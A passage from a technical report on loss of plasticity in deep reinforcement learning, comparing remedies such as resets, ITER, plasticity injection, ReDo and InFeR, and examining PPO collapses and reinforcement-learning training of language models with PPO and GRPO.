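| 4 | 409 | 565 | 585 | 617 |

SAC did slightly worse with four updates per step than with one, whereas all three reset methods did better with four. But with one update per step, standard resets lowered the score on one task, making a cheetah run, from 616 to 530.

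AltNet's advantage didn't come from having more weights, since two smaller networks with the same total size as SAC's did about as well. AltNet performed worse when it kept only the latest 400,000 transitions, and also when the resets stopped after 400,000 steps. The second result suggests that networks keep deteriorating after early training, but it could have another cause, such as worsening value estimates.

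### Replacing the network but keeping its outputs

ITER, the method of Igl and colleagues, transfers the agent's current policy and values to a new network. After a period of ordinary training, a freshly initialised student learns to imitate the current network, the teacher, and then takes its place. The student minimises

α_π L_π + α_V L_V + L_PG + λL_TD

The first two terms measure how much the student's action probabilities and values differ from the teacher's. The last two are ordinary reinforcement-learning losses for the policy and the values. During each transfer, α_π and α_V fall gradually to 0, so the student moves from imitating the teacher to improving on its own. Leaving out the last two terms reduced performance.

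In the main version, the student trains on the same batches as the teacher, so ITER needs more computation but no extra experience. The student's training is still somewhat non-stationary because the teacher continues to learn, but much less so than that of a network that starts from a random policy.

Igl and colleagues tested ITER with PPO. In mazes of up to four connected rooms, it helped most in those with the most rooms. They also trained agents on 500 levels of each of six video games from the ProcGen benchmark and tested them on new levels. ITER raised the average test score even though all the agents already used weight decay. In one game, Climber, it improved test scores without improving training scores.

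The old Climber network could therefore do just as well on its training levels, so ITER improved its generalisation rather than its ability to fit the data. The gain might not come from undoing damage caused by changing data, since Igl and colleagues note that distilling a network into another of the same design can improve test accuracy even when the training data never changed.

Plasticity injection, from Nikishin, Oh and colleagues, preserves the current predictions exactly. In the description by Klein and colleagues, it supplements the network's last layers, called the head h, with two new copies:

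Q(s) = h(s; θ) + h(s; θ₁) − h(s; θ₂)

The method freezes the old head θ and adds two new heads with identical random weights, of which only θ₁ learns. If the old head predicts 50 and both new heads initially output 3, the total is 50 + 3 − 3 = 50. To reach a target of 52, the output of θ₁ only has to rise from 3 to 5. The two extra heads require additional memory and computation.

A reset erases bad value estimates along with damaged weights. Injection keeps the estimates at first, so improvement after an injection is stronger evidence that the damaged weights were the problem. In the example, though, the frozen head continues to supply the 50, so the new head doesn't have to represent a large constant. Injection could therefore help with large targets as well as with dead units. It also leaves the earlier layers as they were, so the network may have lost plasticity even if an injection doesn't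 help.

### Recycling units and growing the network

In ReDo, Sokar and colleagues periodically gave only the dormant units new incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to 0. This leaves predictions unchanged if a unit's output was always 0, and nearly unchanged if it was small. A dead unit adds nothing to the empirical neural tangent kernel. A reset unit with output h responds to some inputs again, so in a network with one hidden layer it immediately adds h(x)h(x′) to the kernel, even though its outgoing weight is 0. Training can then change its outgoing weight and, once that is no longer 0, its incoming weights.

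Sokar and colleagues trained DQN on 17 Atari games for 10 million frames at replay ratios from 0.25 to 2. Performance collapsed at high ratios with ordinary DQN but improved with ReDo. At a ratio of 1, ReDo also outperformed periodic resets and weight decay. Dividing the learning rate by four reduced dormancy and raised scores, but less than ReDo did.

Neither removing dormant units nor widening the network had helped DQN much, so the benefit of recycling dormant units seems to come from giving the network working units during training. Recycling random units or the most active ones instead made performance collapse. This shows that perturbing the network is not enough, but the comparison is harsh because recycling those units also destroys useful features.

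Dormancy is only one kind of damage, and ReDo does not reset units that are active on almost every input. In supervised tests by Lyle and colleagues in 2024, resetting units preserved more plasticity than ordinary training but sometimes slowed learning on individual tasks.

Some designs prevent units from dying. CReLU replaces each unit's output with two, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), where z is the unit's weighted sum. If z is −2, the outputs are 0 and 2. One of the two passes on a gradient unless z is exactly 0. CReLU doubles the layer's number of outputs, and it doesn't stop the weighted sums from shifting in the same direction for every input.

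*Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a small network and grows it. Its TD3 agents begin with about 20% of the full network. The method regularly adds the connections that would have the largest gradients, and prunes units that have stopped responding so that later growth can reuse the space. On a simulated running robot, adding connections at random kept more units active and gave higher returns than starting with the full network, and choosing them by gradient worked better still.

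A small early network also has less capacity to overfit the first data, so these gains don't depend solely on preserving plasticity. Growing the network made results vary widely between runs late in training, so Liu and colleagues added extra training on old experience.

### Staying close to the initial network

InFeR, from the 2022 study of capacity loss by Lyle and colleagues, tries to preserve the features a network starts with. It adds k extra outputs gᵢ that read the same features as the value estimates, and penalises

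Σ ( gᵢ(x; θ) − βgᵢ(x; θ₀) )²

where θ₀ is the initial weights. In the main experiments k was 10 and β was 100, so the network had to reproduce ten of its initial outputs at 100 times their original size. Features that have shrunk to almost nothing can't do this, which is why the penalty protects against feature collapse.

InFeR improved Rainbow's overall result on 57 Atari games, mostly through gains in games where Rainbow had scored well below human players. It improved Double DQN only slightly on average, with large gains only in games with rare rewards. InFeR also slowed learning in some games, including Asteroids and Jamesbond. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced this disadvantage and sometimes reversed it, which suggests that InFeR's penalty had used up capacity the agent needed to estimate values.

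Lyle and colleagues tested whether InFeR's benefit came simply from having random features available. They gave Rainbow the outputs of a separate random network as extra features, and performance didn't improve. InFeR must therefore work by changing how the whole network trains. InFeR also reduced the growing error on the sequence of random MNIST targets, which is direct evidence that it preserves the ability to fit new targets.

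A related penalty, L2Init, pulls each weight towards its initial value instead of towards 0. The initial weights are easy to train from but contain no information about the task. A variation sorts the initial and current weights before comparing them, so individual weights can move far from where they started as long as the overall distribution stays similar.

### Comparisons across methods

Most papers test a new method on their own choice of agents and tasks, which makes results hard to compare. Plasticine, a benchmark from Yuan and colleagues, implements more than 13 methods in a common code base, including resets, normalisation, penalties, activation functions and optimisers. It also records dormant units, feature rank, and weight and gradient norms.

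The benchmark covers ordinary Atari games and tasks with externally imposed changes, such as a new ProcGen level every two million steps. The paper shows learning curves for only one example in each of three settings, which is too few for a general ranking. Its ordinary Atari experiments also use C51, which already learns by classification, so a method that mainly helps with large targets may help less there than it would with a squared-error agent.

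Klein and colleagues review about 50 methods in the April 2026 revision of their survey. They conclude that general techniques from supervised learning, such as normalisation and weight penalties, often outperform methods designed to preserve plasticity. For example, limiting the largest singular value of each weight matrix can reduce dormant units more effectively than ReDo, even though ReDo targets those units directly. They also report that renewing selected units or layers works much better than blanket resets when plasticity loss is severe, but the best method varies between agents and tasks. These conclusions draw on studies with different settings and amounts of tuning, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

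In one comparison in the survey, an optimiser called SAM, which favours flatter regions of the loss, greatly reduced the curvature of an Atari agent's loss. Resets left the curvature much higher but gave better scores, so high curvature can't be the only thing that limits such agents.

### Why higher scores don't identify the cause

Each renewal method changes several things at once. The table shows what happens to four suspected sources of trouble immediately after each one.

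| Problem | Full reset | ITER | Plasticity injection | ReDo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead units | Removed | Removed | Bypassed in the head | Recycled |
| Large weights | Removed | Removed | Bypassed in the head | Mostly kept |
| Features overfitted to early data | Removed | Replaced | Kept below the head | Mostly kept |
| Badly wrong values | Removed | Largely copied | Kept | Largely kept |

If a full reset helps, any of the four problems could have been responsible. Resets may also improve exploration. Klein and colleagues describe evidence that resets make the policy change faster and alter which actions the network overestimates, so the agent tries different actions. A reset could therefore raise an agent's score even if its network had lost no plasticity.

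Layer normalisation is similarly hard to assess, because a normalised agent can score higher thanks to more stable values even while its plasticity declines. This happened in the noise experiments by Bordne and Biedenkapp. Measuring plasticity with probe tasks before and after an intervention would reveal the decline, but many studies report only scores and indirect indicators.

A better control for resets would separate the effect of replacing the weights from the effect of discarding the value estimates. Researchers could give one copy of a poorly performing agent an ordinary critic reset, and give a second copy a new critic trained to reproduce the old one's values on the replay buffer before it takes over. Both critics would have fresh weights, but only the second would keep the old estimates. If both agents improved equally, the likely cause would be damaged weights or features, while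 improvement in only the first would make the old estimates the more likely problem.

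## On-policy learning and the training of language models

DQN and SAC learn from targets that depend heavily on the network's own predictions. PPO relies on such predictions much less, and some methods for training language models have no value network at all. If bootstrapping were necessary for plasticity loss, PPO and these language-model methods should mostly avoid it.

### How PPO mixes returns and predictions

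PPO adjusts its policy network, the actor, according to each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than its value network, the critic, predicted. With V(s) as the critic's prediction for state s, the usual estimate adds up temporal-difference errors:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The critic's target is V(sₜ) + Aₜ. As in PQN's blended returns, λ = 0 gives the one-step target. With λ = 1, the predictions cancel over a complete episode and leave the observed return.

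A common choice is λ = 0.95. In the four-state chain with γ = 0.9 and all predictions at 0, this makes the first target for A (0.9 × 0.95)³, or 0.63, instead of 0. That is close to the correct value of 0.73. Over long stretches of play, the total weight of predictions in each target is γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ). For γ = 0.99 this is 0.83, so under a fixed policy the drift halves about every four rounds instead of every 69.

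The targets still drift as the policy improves. The distribution of visited states also shifts faster without a replay buffer, since PPO discards each batch after a few passes. The actor has no bootstrap target, but its advantages depend on the critic's predictions.

### Changing the environment between rounds

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents for ten rounds and changed the environment after each. In the main task, the agent explores small mazes, starting with 100. It gains a point for each blue jewel and loses one for each red jewel.

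| Condition | Change after each round |
|---|---|
| Permute | The parts of every observation appear in a new, shuffled order |
| Window | 100 new mazes replace the old ones |
| Expand | 100 new mazes join the old ones |

In the permute and window conditions, agents that kept their weights did worse over successive rounds than agents that started each round with fresh ones. In the expand condition, keeping the weights helped on the training mazes but hurt performance on unseen ones. The window result is the most surprising because every set of mazes came from the same distribution.

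Longer runs within a single round showed no collapse, so Juliani and Ash attribute the decline to the imposed changes. By the same reasoning, PPO's own target drift and visitation shift were not enough to cause a collapse in these tasks. The imposed changes were sudden, which probably caused a greater loss of plasticity than the gradual changes Liu and Mou studied would have.

Several remedies from off-policy learning failed in some or all conditions. Resetting the final layer didn't solve the problem in any of the three conditions, and plasticity injection did worse than no remedy in all of them. CReLU failed in the permute condition, though the version tested also halved the number of weights in the affected layers.

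The injection result is weak evidence against the original method. Juliani and Ash applied the method only to the output layers, and later merged the old and new weights by addition and subtraction. Such a merge is possible only if the layers are linear, in which case the enlarged head can't compute anything the old one couldn't. Any damage in the hidden layers would also have remained.

Methods that pull all the weights towards 0 or towards their initial distribution worked better. The best was a continuous form of shrink and perturb, combined with layer normalisation. After every gradient step, it replaced a millionth of each weight with a fresh random value. Without further training, a million steps would leave 37% of each original weight. Layer normalisation alone preserved performance on the training mazes, but on unseen mazes in the permute condition it did worse than no remedy.

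Larger weights and more dead units were both associated with lower rewards. When a statistical model included five indicators together, weight size still predicted training performance, but the number of dead units did not. For performance on unseen mazes, only the number of dead units remained predictive. These correlations across agents with different remedies don't show which quantity caused the lower rewards.

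One experiment imposed no change and used Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent sees new rooms only as it learns to reach them. Continuous shrink and perturb raised the rewards of an agent with an exploration bonus, as did a penalty for moving away from the initial weights. This suggests that an agent's own progress can cause loss of plasticity, but both methods also regularise the network in ways that could help for other reasons.

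### Actors that collapse in unchanging games

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) looked for plasticity loss in ordinary PPO training on six Atari games and four simulated robots. They used separate networks for the actor and critic, and trained the robots with both ReLU and tanh networks. They measured feature rank as the number of directions that account for 99% of the features' variance.

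| Result for the actor | Atari | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Feature rank fell | 5 of 6 games | 7 of 8 combinations of robot and activation |
| Performance collapsed | 3 of 6 games | 3 of 4 robots |

They also gave saved networks the probe task of reproducing the outputs of a randomly initialised network. Both the actor and the critic became worse at this task during training, and the actor's error rose steeply around the time its features collapsed. PPO agents can therefore lose plasticity even when the task they are trained on stays the same.

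In the game Phoenix, the critic's feature rank was still high when the actor collapsed, so a collapse of the critic's features can't have caused this. This is good evidence that a network can lose plasticity without training on its own predictions. Bootstrapping may still contribute, because errors in the critic's predictions affect the advantages used to train the actor.

More passes over each batch brought the collapse sooner, but it still came with fewer passes if training continued long enough. Moalla and colleagues use the number of passes to vary the effects of non-stationarity. Extra passes also add gradient updates, as a higher replay ratio does in DQN, so the comparison can't separate the effects of non-stationarity from those of extra updates.

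PPO's limit on policy changes doesn't reliably protect a collapsed network. PPO stops rewarding an increase in an action's probability when the new probability exceeds the old one by a set proportion, often 20%. It applies this limit to each state separately, but a collapsed network can't change its policy in one state without changing it in others.

Suppose only one feature is left, with a value of 1 in state x and 2 in state y, and the actor chooses between two actions with equal probability. PPO raises the first action's probability in x from 50% to 60%, where the limit takes effect. Because the states share the feature, the same updates raise that probability in y to 69%, well past the limit. Moalla and colleagues found that violations of the limit were most extreme in networks with very low feature rank. In the final stage, all the features were dead and the actor gave the same nearly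 random action probabilities in every state.

Their remedy penalises changes in the last hidden layer's weighted sums from their values in the network that collected the batch. It raised feature rank, reduced the error on the probe task and prevented the performance collapse in Phoenix and NameThisGame. Clearing Adam's running averages after each batch also improved the features but didn't prevent collapse, so outdated optimiser statistics were at most part of the problem.

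Sharing the hidden layers between actor and critic helped in games with frequent rewards and hurt in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. To check that the rarity of rewards caused the harm, the researchers hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, and sharing became harmful. This is consistent with earlier studies, which found that features collapse in value networks with few rewards to learn from.

### When the policy stops exploring

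*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) offers a different explanation for plasticity loss in robot tasks. In these tasks, the actor often outputs an average action μ, and the agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ. Training tends to shrink σ, which makes the gradient with respect to μ grow roughly as 1/σ and the curvature as 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient grows about 10-fold and the curvature about 100-fold. Resetting σ every 500 iterations on a simulated robot arm produced changes close to these predictions.

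Grieco and colleagues tested the idea on Slippery Ant, in which the friction under a four-legged robot changes every two million steps. Ordinary PPO collapsed after about four million steps, while a penalty on large weights prevented the collapse. They noticed that the penalty also kept σ higher. When they removed the penalty but made σ follow the same course, PPO did about as well. Reducing the learning rate in proportion to σ² also prevented the collapse, but rewards stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the other methods.

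With 100 runs per method, this is strong evidence that σ matters on this benchmark. The paper's claim that σ alone fully explains why existing remedies work is too strong. A larger σ also makes the agent try more varied actions, which could raise rewards without changing how well the network fits new targets, and the researchers didn't run probe tasks to measure that fit. A shrinking σ can't explain the Atari collapses that Moalla and colleagues observed, because those agents chose from a fixed list of actions and ended up acting almost at random.

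### Language models with a value network

In reinforcement learning for a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. Training starts from a model that already writes well. For mathematics problems, a single reward usually arrives at the end, when a program checks the answer. The discount factor γ is usually 1.

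Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that ordinary PPO failed when a 32-billion-parameter model had to reason at length. The model's answers became much shorter, and it solved only 5.6% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The critic started as a copy of a model that scores finished answers, and it gave unfinished ones low values. Its predictions therefore tended to rise along an answer, which made early tokens look too good and favoured short answers.

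Bootstrapping added to the problem. With λ = 0.95, the final reward had a weight of only 0.6% in the target for a token 100 places earlier, so for most of a long answer the critic learned almost entirely from its own predictions.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on complete returns while the policy stayed fixed, a step they call value pretraining. During the main training, they used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and λ = 0.95 for the actor's advantages. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) kept both changes and added five more. The table gives AIME scores in percent.

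| Method | Yuan and colleagues | *VAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without value pretraining | Not reported | 11 |
| Full method without separate λ values | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Comparison method without a critic | 35.8 | 50 |

The 29.4% result may not test bootstrapping. Three of the four benchmark scores for that run are identical to those of a run with λ = 1 for both networks, so the critic may already have been learning from complete returns. The corresponding test in *VAPO* is more informative, since the paper attributes the drop from 60% to 33% to the reward signal fading along long answers.

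These failures don't look like plasticity loss. Value pretraining repaired the critic by training it further from its existing weights, so the critic could evidently still learn. Its predictions were wrong when policy training began to use them. With λ = 1, the critic's targets still drift as the policy improves, and *VAPO* gives the critic twice the actor's learning rate so it can keep up. But it reached its best score within 5,000 updates, far fewer than the millions in a typical Atari run. Neither study tested whether the critic became worse at fitting new targets.

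### Comparing answers instead of predicting values

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the critic. It samples several answers to the same problem, gives each a reward R, and computes the advantage as

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. There is no bootstrap target and no value function to fit, so target drift in this report's sense cannot occur. The policy still changes its own training data, because it generates the answers, and it also changes the advantage each answer receives. Once 12 of the 16 are correct, a correct answer has an advantage of only 0.58, although its reward is the same.

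Training with GRPO can stall even if the network is still trainable. When all the answers in a group are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is 0. With 16 answers per group, a model that solves a problem 99% of the time gets all of them correct in 85% of groups, and learns nothing from those groups. A stalled run is therefore poor evidence of plasticity loss unless researchers can show that the model was still getting nonzero advantages.

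*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a related effect, in which training can reduce the number of problems a model solves even when it gets many attempts at each. The paper attributes this to interference, in which learning from some problems makes the model worse at others. Because the model generates its own training data, the problems it could already solve receive most of the reinforcement.

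### A long run with periodic resets

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours, using GRPO on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They maximised

L_GRPO − β KL(π, π_ref)

where the second term penalises the policy π for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, an earlier copy of the model. Simply extending the first stage led to a sharp drop on programming problems. At other times, scores levelled off while the distance from the reference policy jumped.

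The researchers responded by replacing the reference policy with a recent copy of the model and clearing the optimiser's stored averages, and scores began to improve again. Later stages also changed the data, the rewards or the number of answers per problem, but the second stage kept the first stage's settings, so those changes can't explain the recovery in the second stage. Over the whole run, accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 13.9 on coding.

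Unlike the resets that restore plasticity in Atari agents, these resets do not change the model's weights. The same weights could improve again once the penalty and the optimiser had changed, so a lasting loss of plasticity is less likely to have caused the stall. *Scaling Up RL* suggests instead that the penalty had come to dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates. However, the researchers reset the reference policy and the optimiser together, so the relative importance of each is unknown.

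Studies that train models on one task after another disagree about whether the penalty helps. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the penalty failed to prevent forgetting in models trained on images and text, and made new tasks harder to learn. *Reasoning Portability* (2026) reports that without a strong enough penalty, plasticity could fall to zero because the gradients became too small to move the policy away from its usual answers. Both effects are plausible, since a penalty restricts learning but also keeps the model from settling on too few answers. *Reasoning Portability* measures diversity by how much extra attempts help the model solve a problem, which is different from how well its network can fit new targets.

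### Damage from the supervised stage

Developers often fine-tune a language model on example answers before reinforcement learning. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether too much of this fine-tuning makes reinforcement learning less effective. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model for either 2 or 32 epochs, then gave both versions the same GRPO training. They averaged each version's scores over eight benchmarks, five of them in mathematics.

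| Starting model | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for 2 epochs | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| Fine-tuned for 32 epochs | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 epochs, then partly restored | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The restored model was an equal blend of the over-trained model and the original, with some of the units behind its overconfident predictions returned to their original weights. The blend alone reached 17.0. The restored model's gain was large partly because its starting score was low, so comparing final scores is fairer.

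Liu and colleagues call the smaller gain after 32 epochs a loss of plasticity. The over-trained model's weights moved less during GRPO despite larger gradients, which is consistent with that explanation. But its token predictions were also much more certain before GRPO began, so it probably produced less varied answers for GRPO to compare, which could also explain the smaller gain. Fitting both models to the same new set of written answers would help separate these explanations, because the training data wouldn't depend on what each model generates.

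The damage came from repeated training on a fixed dataset, before reinforcement learning had changed any data, so it doesn't support the claim that changing targets are responsible.

### What nobody has measured

None of these studies of long reinforcement-learning runs trained saved language models on a probe task with new targets. The natural baseline for such a test would be the model before reinforcement learning, since a randomly initialised model would know no language. Without that comparison, there is no direct evidence on whether long reinforcement learning makes a language model less able to learn.

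The closest probe measurements come from ordinary language-model training. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained models with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters on an unchanging mixture of eight languages. All three eventually became slower to learn a probe task. Liu and Mou also found that the small language model T5-small became worse at fitting its training data over a series of changing tasks. So language models can lose plasticity even without sudden changes in their training data, but these models are far smaller than those that companies train with reinforcement learning.

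The PPO results are just as hard to apply to language models. Moalla and colleagues trained small networks from random weights, without normalisation layers, whereas modern language models have normalisation layers and begin reinforcement learning with features from extensive pretraining. Those differences could make language models more resistant to feature collapse, but testing this would require measurements on the models themselves.
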